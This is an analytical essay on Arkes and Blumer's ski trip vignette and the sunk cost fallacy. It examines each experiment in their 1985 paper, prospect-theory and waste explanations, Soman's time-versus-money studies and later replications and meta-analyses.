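# Arkes and Blumer's ski trip problem and the sunk cost fallacy

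## The ski trip problem and the rule it tests

In the ski trip problem, a person has paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a ski trip to Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then finds that both trips fall on the same weekend. Neither payment is refundable. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked college students which trip they would choose, and about half chose Michigan. The problem has since become a standard demonstration of the sunk cost fallacy.

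A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and cannot recover, whichever option they choose. Examples include the price of a non-refundable ticket, the year someone spent training for a job they now hate, and the first half hour of a bad film. The sunk cost effect is the observed tendency to favour an option because one has already spent more on it. People who consider that tendency an error of reasoning call it the sunk cost fallacy. The distinction matters because an experiment can show that people behave this way without showing that they are wrong to.

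### The rule

Under the rule in traditional economic theory, a choice should depend only on the costs and benefits that differ between the options. A cost that a person bears whichever option they choose gives them no reason to prefer one over another, so they should ignore it.

A payment drops out of the decision when it is the same whichever option the skier chooses. Most past payments meet this condition, but so do some future ones. If two resorts both charge $30 for ski hire, the skier can ignore that $30 when choosing between them. A ticket that is still fully refundable is not a sunk cost, however long ago its owner bought it, because using it means giving up the refund.

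The economist Richard Thaler illustrated the rule with a story about a snowstorm, and he recalled the real incident behind it in his Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth published. He and his friend Jeffrey had free tickets to a professional basketball game in Buffalo, normally a 75-minute drive from Rochester, where Thaler was a graduate student. A snowstorm came and they stayed home. Jeffrey remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price for the tickets. Thaler thought Jeffrey was right about how people behave but could not reconcile this with the theory he was studying.

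Arkes and Blumer adapted a snowstorm example from a 1980 paper by Thaler. In their version, a man wins a free ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy a $12 ticket and come with him. A blizzard begins. The winner decides that the discomfort of sitting in the storm would outweigh his enjoyment of the game, and says he is staying home. The friend objects that he does not want to waste his $12.

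If g is the enjoyment of the game and c is the misery of the storm, both in dollars, the winner gets g − c by going and 0 by staying home. The friend gets g − c − 12 by going and −12 by staying home. The friend is $12 worse off than the winner in either case, but the difference between going and staying is g − c for both. If c is larger than g, both should stay home.

The story is flawed as evidence about real people because only one of the men paid, and people who pay to see football may well like it more than people who win their tickets on the radio. A paying spectator who goes despite the snow might have a larger g. The ski trip problem avoids this difficulty because the same person has paid for both trips and chooses between them.

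### The vignette, condition by condition

The ski trip problem is what psychologists call a vignette, a short imagined situation that ends in a question about what one would do. It is only a few sentences long, and almost every condition in it rules out a good reason for choosing Michigan.

In the ski trip problem, the respondent has spent $100 on a weekend trip to Michigan and, several weeks later, $50 on a weekend trip to Wisconsin. The problem tests whether this difference in price affects which trip the respondent prefers. If the prices were equal, nobody could prefer Michigan because they had spent more on it.

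The respondent also expects to enjoy the Wisconsin trip more. Without this condition, Michigan would be a sensible guess for the better trip, because a $100 trip is usually better than a $50 one. Arkes and Blumer fixed the ranking so that nobody would need to guess it from the price. They did not specify how much more enjoyable Wisconsin would be, but under the rule any margin above zero is enough.

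The respondent discovers the clash of dates only while putting the new Wisconsin ticket into a wallet. The clash rules out taking both trips, and the late discovery makes the double booking an accident. Someone who bought the Wisconsin ticket knowing about the clash would presumably have given up on Michigan already, so there would be no point in asking which trip they would choose.

The bans on resale and refunds matter because they make both payments strictly sunk. Without the ban on refunds, a respondent might assume that a shop would take back the Wisconsin ticket, which it sold a minute ago, but not the Michigan ticket, which it sold several weeks ago. The respondent could then return the Wisconsin ticket, recover $50 and go to Michigan, which would be good forward-looking reasoning as long as Wisconsin's extra enjoyment was worth less than $50.

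Finally, the respondent must use one ticket and not the other. That rules out staying home, and it rules out splitting the weekend.

Arkes and Blumer did not mention the journey, and some of their respondents were students in Ohio, which borders Michigan but not Wisconsin. A student who thought about the drive had a reason to prefer Michigan that had nothing to do with the $100. The natural reading is that the expected enjoyment of a trip already takes the drive into account, but the wording does not require this.

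With the conditions in place, the argument takes two lines. Let u(Wisconsin) and u(Michigan) stand for what each weekend is worth to the respondent, in dollars. The respondent has paid $100 + $50 = $150 and will not see any of it again. The options are:

- Wisconsin: u(Wisconsin) − 150
- Michigan: u(Michigan) − 150

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the payments and leaves u(Wisconsin) − u(Michigan), which is positive by stipulation, so the respondent should go to Wisconsin. The size of the payments is irrelevant. If the Michigan trip had cost $1,000, both lines would end in −1,050 and the difference would be the same.

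To arrive at Michigan, one has to subtract from each trip's value the price of the ticket it leaves unused. This compares u(Wisconsin) − 100 with u(Michigan) − 50, so Michigan comes out ahead whenever Wisconsin's extra enjoyment is worth less than $50. Subtracting each trip's own price instead compares u(Wisconsin) − 50 with u(Michigan) − 100, which favours Wisconsin by even more than enjoyment alone does.

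This fits the explanation Arkes and Blumer favoured, that people do not want to appear wasteful. Throwing away a $100 ticket looks more wasteful than throwing away a $50 one. But this comparison counts only the unused ticket. The respondent has paid for both, so the total spent is $150 whichever trip they choose.

### Experiment 1

The respondents were college students in Ohio and Oregon, and each answered only one question in the series. Of the 61 who got the ski trip problem, 33 (54%) chose Michigan and 28 (46%) chose Wisconsin.

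Arkes and Blumer put a 99% confidence interval of 30 to 62% around the percentage who chose Wisconsin. Roughly, that is the range of true percentages that are plausible given a sample of this size. They compared it with a prediction of 100%, reasoning that everyone who follows the rule and accepts the story as told must choose Wisconsin. Since 100% is far outside the interval, they rejected the prediction and concluded that the larger sunk cost of the Michigan trip was obviously influencing many of the choices.

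The interval includes 50%, so these numbers cannot show that most students would pick Michigan. The argument doesn't depend on a majority, though. It rests on the large gap between the 46% who chose Wisconsin and the 100% expected if everyone chose the trip they would enjoy more. The word "obviously" is harder to defend. Experiment 1 shows that many students did not choose the trip they were supposed to expect to enjoy more, but we can only infer that the $100 was their reason, because no comparison group chose between the same two trips without having paid. Arkes and Blumer later ran a version in which the trip was free.

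### Using a ticket and finishing a plane

A vignette about an aircraft, from Experiment 3 of the same paper, gave a much stronger result. The respondent is the president of an airline company that has invested $10 million in a "radar-blank" plane, which conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm begins selling a radar-blank plane that is much faster and far more economical. Asked whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds to finish the company's own plane, 41 of 48 students said yes. A different group read a version in which the company has spent nothing on such a plane, and an employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research funds to develop one. The same superior rival is already on the market, and only 10 of 60 students said yes.

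The plane vignette's result is 85% against 17%, and unlike the ski trip, it has a comparison group. But the two vignettes pose different kinds of choice, so the plane is not simply a stronger demonstration of the same thing.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, a statistical review of earlier studies, distinguished utilization decisions from progress decisions. A utilization decision, as in the ski trip problem, is a choice about using something already paid for, with no further spending needed. A progress decision, as in the plane problem, is a choice about whether to spend more on an unfinished project. The two criteria were whether the person must invest further to get any benefit, and the status of the investment. A ticket holder can enjoy the benefit straight away by using the ticket, while the benefit of a project is pending until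 the project is complete.

The early definitions blurred this distinction. Thaler's 1980 definition covered only utilization, where paying for the right to use something makes people use it more. Arkes and Blumer widened it to "a greater tendency to continue an endeavor" after investing money, effort or time, which covers both utilization and progress decisions. Their paper opens with a progress decision on a national scale, whether to continue the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway. In November 1981, Senator Denton argued that terminating the project after investing $1.1 billion would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars".

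In progress decisions, people can have reasons to continue other than the money already spent, and these are hard to rule out. One is the hope that the plane will still sell. In Experiment 4, Arkes and Blumer asked new groups of students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those who read that the project was nearly complete gave it 41 on average, and those who read that it had not begun gave it 34. The difference is modest, and Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led to the decision to invest or followed from it. Either way, some of the students who voted to finish the plane may have been counting on it to succeed.

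Another reason is the wish to finish things. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, proposed that sunk costs and the need to complete a project influence a decision maker at the same time, partly independently and partly in combination. Both are substantial when a project is 90% complete.

The two versions of Experiment 3 also differ in what the money buys. In the first, about $1 million more finishes a $10 million plane, while in the second, $1 million buys a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed that students might expect the $1 million plane to be cheap and inferior, so in Experiment 5 they raised the employee's proposal to $10 million. The answers were the same, 10 in favour and 50 against, but saying yes now cost ten times as much. The president whose project is nearly done can get a $10 million plane for about $1 million, and no version offers that deal to a company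 that has spent nothing. A student who ignored past spending could therefore say yes to the first version and no to the other two. The published counts don't show how much of the gap between 85% and 17% comes from this difference.

None of these complications applies to the ski trip. The respondent is not asked to spend more money, there is no project to complete, and no lucky outcome can turn the unused ticket into a good purchase. Arkes and Blumer described Experiment 1 and a field experiment on theater tickets as "relatively pure", and conceded that their more complex stories allowed other explanations.

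Later evidence suggests that the sunk cost effect changes with time differently in utilization and progress decisions, although its average size is similar in both. Roth and colleagues put the difference between people with high and low sunk costs at 0.58 standard deviations for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, and the gap between those figures was not statistically significant. In utilization decisions, the effect was weaker the longer the delay between paying for something and deciding whether to use it. In progress decisions, a long delay was associated with a stronger effect, but this result is harder to interpret because the money spent also tends to accumulate as a project drags on.

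People's answers to the ski trip problem also do not predict their answers to the airline problem. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (2025), which tested the ski trip and similar vignettes on 395 people in two experiments, reports a correlation of −0.02 between the two. Single yes-or-no answers are noisy, so a high correlation is not to be expected, but airline vignettes correlated with each other at 0.32. The fact that 41 of 48 students would finish the plane therefore lends little support to any particular interpretation of the 33 out of 61 in the ski trip problem.

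## What the choice of the costlier trip shows

Arkes and Blumer offered two explanations for why someone would give up the better weekend to use a $100 ticket. One is the wish not to appear wasteful. The other comes from prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses. Both apply only if the $100 payment drew students to Michigan, and two later experiments in the same paper give reason to doubt that it did.

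### The wish not to waste

Arkes and Blumer tested the waste explanation with a scenario about two identical TV dinners (Experiment 6). The respondent buys one on sale for $3, invites a friend over, and goes back for a second, which now costs $5. Once both dinners are hot, the friend calls to say he is ill. The respondent can eat only one and must throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner.

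The 21-to-2 split is good evidence that price mattered. Careless students would have picked the two dinners about equally often, and a split this lopsided would then happen by chance only about once in 15,000 times. The $5 price can't be a sign of better food, because the dinners are identical.

However, the student gives up no enjoyment by eating the $5 dinner. The price only breaks a tie, whereas in the ski trip problem it has to outweigh a better weekend. The 21 students may have felt that throwing away $5 was worse than throwing away $3, but nothing in their answers suggests they would have eaten a worse dinner for that reason. It is surprising that 54% would let price override their enjoyment when only 24% let it break a tie. The comparison is rough, since the ski tickets differ by $50 instead of $2 and the ski trip problem has no "no preference" option.

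Experiment 7 tested whether the fear of waste could stop people from spending. Respondents imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offered them a press for $10,000 that was 50% faster than their current one and cost about half as much to run. Of the respondents who were told they had bought trucks, 49 of 64 (77%) would buy the competitor's press, compared with 43 of 81 (53%) of those who were told they had bought a press. Some of those who refused wrote that they already had a good, new and expensive press.

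That reluctance to buy a second press could come from fear of waste, but it could also be sensible business, since a company that has just doubled its printing speed may have little use for more. Arkes and Blumer got the same pattern when they repeated the experiment without a difference in the machines' absolute speed. This gives some support to the fear-of-waste explanation, but an owner with a week-old press might still have less need for another.

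A cleaner test keeps the money fixed and changes only whether something goes to waste. Arkes ran one in 1996, and Zhu and Feldman repeated it with 659 American adults in *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (2025). The respondent's company has spent $80,000 developing cloth for tents, and the project is 90% complete when a rival brings out a tent that is cheaper, lighter and more durable. If the respondent abandons the project, the company can sell the cloth for $10,000, as scrap in one version and to a roofer who will make a tarpaulin from it in the other. Someone who cares only about money should make the same choice in both versions.

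When the cloth would become scrap, 70% chose to finish the tent, compared with 60% when the roofer would use it. In Arkes's much smaller original study, the figures were 88% and 66%. Waste therefore seems to matter, but 60% chose to finish even when the cloth would be used, so their reasons must mostly be something other than avoiding waste. The 10-point difference also came mainly from people who had already answered other questions about waste. The 225 people who saw the tent question first showed no clear difference, though Zhu and Feldman warned that this group was too small to be conclusive.

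The other two scenarios in that study involved waste without a choice about continuing an investment. In one, a man who has turned down a discounted pack of three film tickets must decide whether to pay full price for a third film. As in 1996, respondents tended to think him less likely to buy than a man who never had the offer, but they rated avoiding waste lowest of four possible reasons for their answer. In the other, Arkes had found people more willing to buy new tax software if the discount came as a rebate for handing in last year's program. Zhu and Feldman found 65% willing with the rebate and 61% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

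### A separate account for each ticket

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, often their current position, rather than by total wealth. A curve called the value function gives the subjective value of each gain or loss. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and the curve flattens as gains or losses grow, so going from a $100 loss to a $110 loss hurts less than losing the first $10.

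Arkes and Blumer used the flattening to explain why people keep investing in failing projects. Someone who has already lost a lot is on the flat part of the curve, where a further loss adds little pain and a gain of the same size brings a lot of relief. They will therefore take risks they would have refused at the start. Arkes and Blumer cited a 1956 finding that racetrack bettors favor long shots most in the last race of the day, when many of them are behind. In prospect theory, people also give extra weight to losses that are certain, so abandoning the radar-blank plane, which makes the loss of $10 million certain, looks worse than a slim chance of success.

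A taste for risk does not explain the choice of ski trip, because the $150 is gone for certain whichever trip is taken.

Thaler's explanation of the snowstorm doesn't need a gamble. It starts from a spectator with a free ticket who is exactly indifferent about going, because the value of the game, v(g), equals the pain of the storm, −v(−c). The friend who paid $12 will then want to go, because

v(g) + v(−(c + 12)) > v(−12)

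This is the inequality as Arkes and Blumer print it, except that they use a separate symbol for the loss side of the curve. The left side is the value of going, with the storm and the ticket price felt as one combined loss, and the right side is the value of staying home. Because the curve flattens as losses grow, the storm adds less pain on top of a $12 loss than it would cause by itself, while the game is just as enjoyable.

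The storm adds a new cost to an old one. The ski trip has no such new cost, and Arkes and Blumer did not apply the inequality to it. To derive the choice of Michigan from prospect theory, we also have to assume that people keep mental accounts, which are separate tallies of the cost and benefit of each purchase. Buying the Michigan ticket opens an account at −$100, and buying the Wisconsin ticket opens another at −$50. Going on one trip adds its enjoyment to that trip's account, and the other trip's account closes with only the cost in it.

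An illustration with numbers helps here. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated a value function from people's choices between gambles, with v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(−x) = −2.25x^0.88 for losses. Nobody fitted these values to ski trips, so only the pattern matters:

- Closing the $100 Michigan account unused: v(−100) ≈ −129
- Closing the $50 Wisconsin account unused: v(−50) ≈ −70
- Closing one account for the whole weekend, whichever trip is used: v(−150) ≈ −185

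Leaving the Michigan ticket unused hurts about 59 units more than leaving the Wisconsin ticket unused. But if the respondent pools the tickets into a single $150 loss, that difference disappears, so the flattening curve alone does not explain the choice of Michigan.

The 59 units also leave out the ticket that the respondent uses, which cost money too. Suppose the Michigan weekend is worth $100 to the respondent. If the respondent goes there, the Michigan account closes at zero and the Wisconsin account at −70. If the respondent goes to Wisconsin instead, the Michigan account closes at −129, so the Wisconsin account must close at +59 or higher to make up the difference. That takes a net gain of about $103 after the $50 ticket, so the weekend must be worth about $153. On these assumptions, the respondent picks Michigan unless Wisconsin is worth at least $53 more.

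If each weekend is worth less than about $70, and Wisconsin is worth only slightly more than Michigan, the same arithmetic favours Wisconsin, because the Michigan account would close well below zero even after the trip. The ski trip problem doesn't specify what either weekend is worth, so mental accounts can produce the choice of Michigan but don't strictly predict it.

The waste and mental accounting explanations usually predict the same choice, but a small change to the problem could separate them. Suppose a stranger could have the respondent's unused ticket for free. The respondent's mental account would show the same loss, but neither ticket would go to waste. If many people then switched to Wisconsin, that would favour the waste explanation.

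### The free version

Experiment 9 removed the payments. In its scenario, a disc jockey calls to tell the respondent that they have won a free ski trip to either Michigan or Wisconsin. The respondent thinks they will prefer Wisconsin, then calls a travel agent and learns that the Michigan trip is worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Asked which trip they would go on, 44 students chose Michigan and 42 chose Wisconsin.

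In the version where people had won the trips in a radio contest, and so had no sunk cost, 51% chose the more expensive trip, compared with 54% in the original problem. This casts doubt on the claim that the $100 payment was obviously influencing people in Experiment 1.

Arkes and Blumer read the result differently because they had designed the experiment to test personal involvement, reasoning that people should mind waste more when their own money is at stake. In Experiment 8, they described the radar-blank plane as the project of a fictional company, Acme, instead of casting the respondent as the company's president, and support for finishing the plane fell from 85% to 64%. They expected a free ski trip to weaken the effect in the same way. When it did not, they concluded that the evidence on personal involvement was equivocal.

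Personal involvement may well matter in progress decisions. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw reported in 1976 that business students put more money into a failing option when they felt responsible for choosing it, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for that finding. But this cannot make the free version a case of sunk cost. Anyone who reads Experiment 9 as a sunk cost effect that survived without personal involvement first has to assume that there was a sunk cost.

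A simpler reading is that many students are drawn to a $100 trip whether or not they have paid for it. People commonly use price as a guide to quality, and the respondent only *thinks* they will prefer Wisconsin. Learning that Michigan sells for twice as much gives them a reason to reconsider, since its slopes or hotel may be better. This inference is especially tempting in the free version, where the respondent learns the prices after forming a preference. In the paid version, they already know both prices when they form it, so their preference should be harder to change.

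Some students may also have felt that taking a $50 prize instead of a $100 one was a waste, even though no ticket would go unused. Others may have thought they could afford to buy the $50 trip some other time, which is sound forward-looking reasoning.

This doesn't prove that people in Experiment 1 had the same motives. The two groups could have reached similar percentages for different reasons, with price serving as a sign of quality in the free version and as a sunk cost in the paid one. But Experiment 9 is the closest thing in the paper to a comparison group for the ski trip, and its results show no sign that paying made a difference.

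### The same question again

In Experiment 10, Arkes and Blumer gave the original paid version to 181 more students to see whether studying economics would make them less prone to the sunk cost fallacy. One group was an economics class whose professor handed out the question. These students had learned about sunk cost earlier that semester in lectures and in their textbook. The second group was psychology students who had taken an economics course, and the third was psychology students who had not.

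| Version and respondents | Chose Michigan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, Experiment 1 | 33 of 61 | 54% |
| Free, Experiment 9 | 44 of 86 | 51% |
| Paid, Experiment 10: economics class | 20 of 61 | 33% |
| Paid, Experiment 10: psychology students, some economics | 19 of 59 | 32% |
| Paid, Experiment 10: psychology students, no economics | 22 of 61 | 36% |

The three groups in Experiment 10 gave similar answers, and Arkes and Blumer concluded that general instruction in economics does not lessen the effect. That conclusion is a little too strong for the sample. In the two groups with economics instruction combined, 32.5% chose Michigan, 4 percentage points less than in the group without it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 18 points lower to 11 points higher, so the data are compatible both with no benefit and with a reduction of about half in the share choosing Michigan.

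The drop since Experiment 1 is more striking, and Arkes and Blumer did not comment on it. Only 61 of the 181 students (34%) chose Michigan. Economics courses cannot explain the drop, because the rate was nearly as low among students who had never taken one.

The following differences do not appear in the paper. They are calculated from its published counts, with 95% confidence intervals:

- Experiment 1 (paid) minus Experiment 9 (free): 3 points, from −13 to 19
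- Experiment 10 (paid) minus Experiment 9 (free): −17 points, from −30 to −5
- Experiment 1 (paid) minus Experiment 10 (paid): 20 points, from 6 to 35

If having paid $100 makes people more likely to choose Michigan, the first two figures should be positive. The first is close to zero, with an interval wide enough to include a fair-sized effect in either direction. The second is clearly negative. In the two paid experiments combined, 94 of 242 people (39%) chose Michigan, 12 points below the free version, with an interval from 25 points below to almost no difference.

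These results do not establish that paying for a trip puts people off it. Arkes and Blumer did not randomly assign students across these experiments, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected their answers. The paper does not give the mix of Ohio and Oregon students for each experiment, though the local radio station in the free version suggests that its students were in Ohio, which borders Michigan. The third difference shows how much the makeup of a group could matter, because two groups answered an identically worded question and their answers differed by 20 points. With a gap that large, comparisons between groups that answered different questions are hard to trust.

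### The missing comparison group

Arkes and Blumer compared the share of people who chose Wisconsin with 100%, not with the share in another group. By that test, all four groups that answered the paid version show the sunk cost effect. But many things besides sunk costs can push the share below 100%.

Suppose a share s of respondents choose Michigan because they paid more for it. Another share q choose it because a $100 trip appeals to them whoever paid, perhaps because they doubt that the cheaper trip would really be more fun. A further share e miss the sentence about enjoyment and pick at random. Everyone else chooses Wisconsin. Then

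share choosing Michigan = s + q + e/2

Rejecting the 100% prediction shows that this sum is above zero, but not that s is. In Experiment 10 the sum is 34%, which could be entirely people honoring sunk costs or entirely the other two groups. For random picking alone to produce the 34%, two thirds of the students would have to have missed the sentence. That seems too many, but random picking only has to account for part of the total.

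*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* makes both of these criticisms of sunk cost research as a whole. It argues that much of what researchers call sunk cost "looks like simple carelessness & thoughtlessness", and that people may not take the payoffs in a simple model at face value. The ski trip problem is especially vulnerable to the second criticism, because the whole argument depends on respondents believing that they would enjoy the $50 trip more, and the only support for this is a sentence telling them that they think so.

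A comparison group would remove the problem. Suppose both trips normally sell for $100. One group of respondents is told they paid $100 for Michigan and $50 for Wisconsin, and the other is told they paid $75 for each. In both versions, they have spent $150 and expect to enjoy Wisconsin more, and the usual prices give no reason to think either trip is better. If respondents are assigned to the versions at random, q and e should be about the same in both groups. Since s is zero when the tickets cost the same, subtracting the Michigan share in the $75 group from the share in the other group leaves s. Asking everyone at the end which trip they expected to enjoy more would also identify those who had missed or rejected the condition.

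Arkes and Blumer used a comparison group for the plane problem, and later researchers have made similar comparisons. In the second study of *The feeling of throwing good money after bad*, for example, the same participants answered sunk cost scenarios and matching versions with little or no investment.

Even with a comparison group, the answers would still be predictions. Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, note that most research on the sunk cost bias has asked people to predict actions instead of putting them in the situation. A student who ticks "Michigan" is guessing what they would do, without giving up a better weekend, and may be relying on a general belief that people hate to waste an expensive ticket.

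## Later tests of the same kind of choice

In 1995 Tan and Yates changed the ski weekend to a summer holiday. As Roth and colleagues describe the scenario, participants chose between vacations that cost different amounts, and they leaned towards the more expensive one whatever their background in economic decision-making. In 2005 Greitemeyer and colleagues asked bank employees about a vacation they had already paid for, and even those with training in economic decisions showed the sunk cost effect. This fits Experiment 10, in which economics courses made little difference.

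Tan and Yates also examined explicit estimates of future returns. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites their paper among several as evidence that people stop honoring sunk costs when someone spells out the costs of continuing. The ski trip problem doesn't specify how much better Wisconsin would be. A respondent who read that Wisconsin was worth $80 to them and Michigan $60 could compare the two values directly, and might be less easily distracted by the ticket prices.

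### Money or time

Dilip Soman kept the structure of the ski trip problem but varied whether the respondent had spent money or time. His 2001 study asked 122 students in Hong Kong to imagine having tickets to a play and a rock concert on the same evening. They expected to like the concert more and could not exchange either ticket. In one version, they had earned the theater ticket with 15 hours of work for a literature professor and the concert ticket with 5 hours of work for a music professor. In the other, they had bought both tickets, and the theater ticket had cost more. In the money version, 61.7% chose the theater, compared with 4.8% in the time version.

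Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated this with 821 American adults. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected any data. The money version used amounts of $225 and $75, to allow for inflation and higher minimum wages. This time 48.2% chose the theater when the cost was money and 13.3% when it was time. The gap shrank from 57 percentage points to 35 but remained large. About 40% of the people who started the survey were not in the final sample, mostly because they failed a comprehension question, and failures were more common in the money versions. Including those people did not change the conclusions.

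The difference between the two versions rules out some of the mundane explanations for the ski trip result. Petrov and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random, and both had the same two events and the same stated preference. People who prefer theater in general, or who skipped the sentence about enjoyment, should therefore be about equally common in both. Together they can account for at most the 13.3% who chose the theater in the time version, so the other 35 percentage points in the money version must have something to do with money.

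The time version also gives some reassurance about the ski trip problem, because 87% of respondents in that version chose the event they were supposed to prefer. Most people can evidently accept a preference assigned by a vignette, at least when no price suggests the opposite preference.

But the contrast doesn't rule out the objection that people treat price as a sign of quality, because a price of $225 is a much stronger hint that a show is good than the number of hours a professor wants for a ticket. People in the money version could choose the theater because they have spent more on it or because they infer that it is better. A version in which the student wins both tickets, with the same prices printed on them, would help separate these explanations.

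Soman's explanation was that people keep mental accounts for money but find this difficult for time, because they cannot store or replace it and are not used to adding it up. Two other parts of the replication are evidence against this. In one, a student has spent 30 hours designing a rocket engine for a competition and can either finish it in 10 more hours or spend 10 hours on an equally good solar-powered pump. The previous year's winner had worked on a similar engine. Soman found that 20.4% chose the engine after spending time on it and 19.0% chose it after spending no time, so the time already spent seemed to have no influence. Petrov and colleagues found 34.5% and 7.1%, a bigger difference than the one they found for money (31.0% and 10.9%). This is a progress decision, so the wish to finish things may have contributed, but it is hard to argue that people simply ignore time they have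 already spent.

The other part tested whether teaching people to think of time as money would make them honor sunk time. Among Soman's 72 students, a classroom discussion of the economic value of time moved the average preference towards the theater, from 4.52 to 6.36 on a nine-point scale. In the replication, a short reading passage moved it from 2.83 to 3.06, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading a passage is a weaker lesson than a class, so the failure is not decisive. The difference between sunk money and sunk time still looks reliable for concert tickets, but the reason for it is unclear.

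### The ski trip wording again

*On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* reports two experiments in which English-speaking adults answered the ski trip problem in its original wording, 198 in one and 100 in the other. These repeat Arkes and Blumer's Experiment 1 in substance, but they had a different purpose, and neither is a large direct replication like the one Petrov and colleagues carried out for Soman's problem.

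With each answer scored as 0 or 1, the averages were 0.31 and 0.29. The paper does not specify which answer counts as 1. If it is Michigan, about 30% chose the more expensive trip, which is close to the 34% in Experiment 10 and far below the famous 54% in Experiment 1.

Another 97 people read a version in which the Michigan trip was for two and the respondent's partner had already agreed to it. The average was 0.52. More people may have chosen Michigan, since a partner who expects to go there is a good reason to choose it, whatever the ticket cost. But the scoring may also have differed between the two versions. Soman's time problem, which the same people answered, has an average of 0.84 in the private condition and 0.15 in the social one. It is much more likely that the two conditions were scored in opposite directions than that people changed their choices so sharply. In that case, 16%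 and 15% chose the theater, close to the 13.3% that Petrov and colleagues found.

The paper's main question was whether different vignettes measure the same tendency. The first experiment used seven questions from Arkes and Blumer: the ski trip, the TV dinners, the printing press and four versions of the radar-blank plane. The second used four of Arkes and Blumer's questions, two of Soman's and six new ones about everyday matters such as a slow supermarket queue and a dull television series. The researchers used a coefficient called omega to estimate how much of the variation in people's total scores comes from something the questions have in common. A value of 0.7 to 0.8 is usually acceptable.

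In the first experiment, omega was 0.57. In the second, it was 0.13 for the private versions of the six established vignettes and 0.34 for the social versions. With the new questions added, it was 0.18 for the private versions and 0.14 for the social ones. The ski trip was one of the worst items, and dropping it from the first set would have raised omega to 0.63.

The example question printed for the first experiment is Arkes and Blumer's comparison version of the Acme plane problem, in which the company has not yet spent anything, so someone who says yes is not honoring a sunk cost. Answers to it correlated with answers to the other plane questions, presumably because some people like the idea of the plane, so even the 0.57 partly reflects opinions about the plane. If the researchers scored some questions in the second experiment in the opposite direction from others within the same condition,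 that alone would lower omega.

Even taken at face value, the low reliability is compatible with a difference between group averages. If every respondent had the same 30% chance of deciding on the basis of a sunk cost, independently on each vignette, nobody's answer to one vignette would help to predict their answer to another. Omega would then be about zero, yet the sunk cost would still change many answers in every group that faced one. Low reliability does undermine using a single answer to sort people into those who are prone to the fallacy and those who aren't. It also makes it risky to apply an explanation of one vignette to another.

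Correlations with other traits were also unstable. In the first experiment, only answers to the ski trip vignette correlated (at −0.17) with scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people check a tempting wrong answer before giving it. In the second experiment, the only vignette whose answers correlated with those scores was a new one about a holiday won in a lottery.

### The average effect

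Roth and colleagues averaged 38 effects for utilization decisions and found d = 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.80. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. At d = 0.58, the average person with high sunk costs favors the option more strongly than about 72% of people with low or no sunk costs.

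By a standard conversion, d = 0.58 implies that if 30% of people would choose Michigan when sunk costs are equal, about 55% would choose it after paying more for it. The ends of the interval correspond to about 45% and 65%. The difference between the paid and free versions of the ski trip (54% against 51%) converts to a d of only about 0.07.

The effects in the review varied widely, so the effect in any particular study could be well above or below 0.58. They were weaker in older people and stronger in students. That might help explain why the adults in the 2025 experiments, whose average age was about 41, seem to have chosen Michigan less often than the students in Experiment 1. It cannot explain the result of Experiment 10, whose respondents were also students.

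Gourville and Soman used the term "payment depreciation" for the weakening of the sunk cost effect with time after payment. In their 1998 study of attendance at a basketball game, attendance was highest soon after payment. In the ski trip problem, the $100 for Michigan was paid several weeks before the choice, and the $50 for Wisconsin only a minute before. If payments lose influence over time, the problem is slightly biased against the result that Arkes and Blumer were looking for, and more people might choose Michigan if both tickets were bought on the same day.

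The review's average may be too high because it covers work from 1976 to 2013, before psychologists and economists routinely preregistered their studies by publicly recording their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Without preregistration, researchers can easily report only the analysis that worked, and journals can end up publishing mostly positive results. Both inflate an average. Roth and colleagues did search for theses and working papers, which should reduce the bias from what journals publish but not from how researchers choose their analyses.

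They also warn that some of the effects they pooled may mix sunk costs with other influences, above all in progress decisions. If several studies of tickets and holidays let people treat a high price as a sign of quality, averaging them gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of sunk cost and perceived quality, but can't separate the two.

### Decisions with something at stake

Arkes and Blumer also studied real purchases, which addresses the complaint that vignettes are only imaginary. In Experiment 2, they sold season tickets for the Ohio University Theater's 1982–83 season and counted how many tickets people used. The first 60 people who came to the ticket window for a season ticket took part. After each buyer asked for one, the seller charged the normal $15 or gave a discount of $2 or $7, in a random order set beforehand. The seller described the discounts as a promotion.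 Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who were buying as couples, since couples would decide together whether to attend. They used color-coded ticket stubs to track the other 54 buyers' attendance at ten plays.

| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

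The theater study is much better designed than the ski trip problem. The buyers had decided to buy before they learned about any discount, so the groups should have been equally keen on theater. The price is also a poor guide to quality, since everyone was buying the same ten plays, though a buyer might have wondered why the theater needed a promotion. Arkes and Blumer considered whether the discount groups went less because they had more money for other entertainment, but rejected this explanation because a $2 discount comes to about 6 cents a week.

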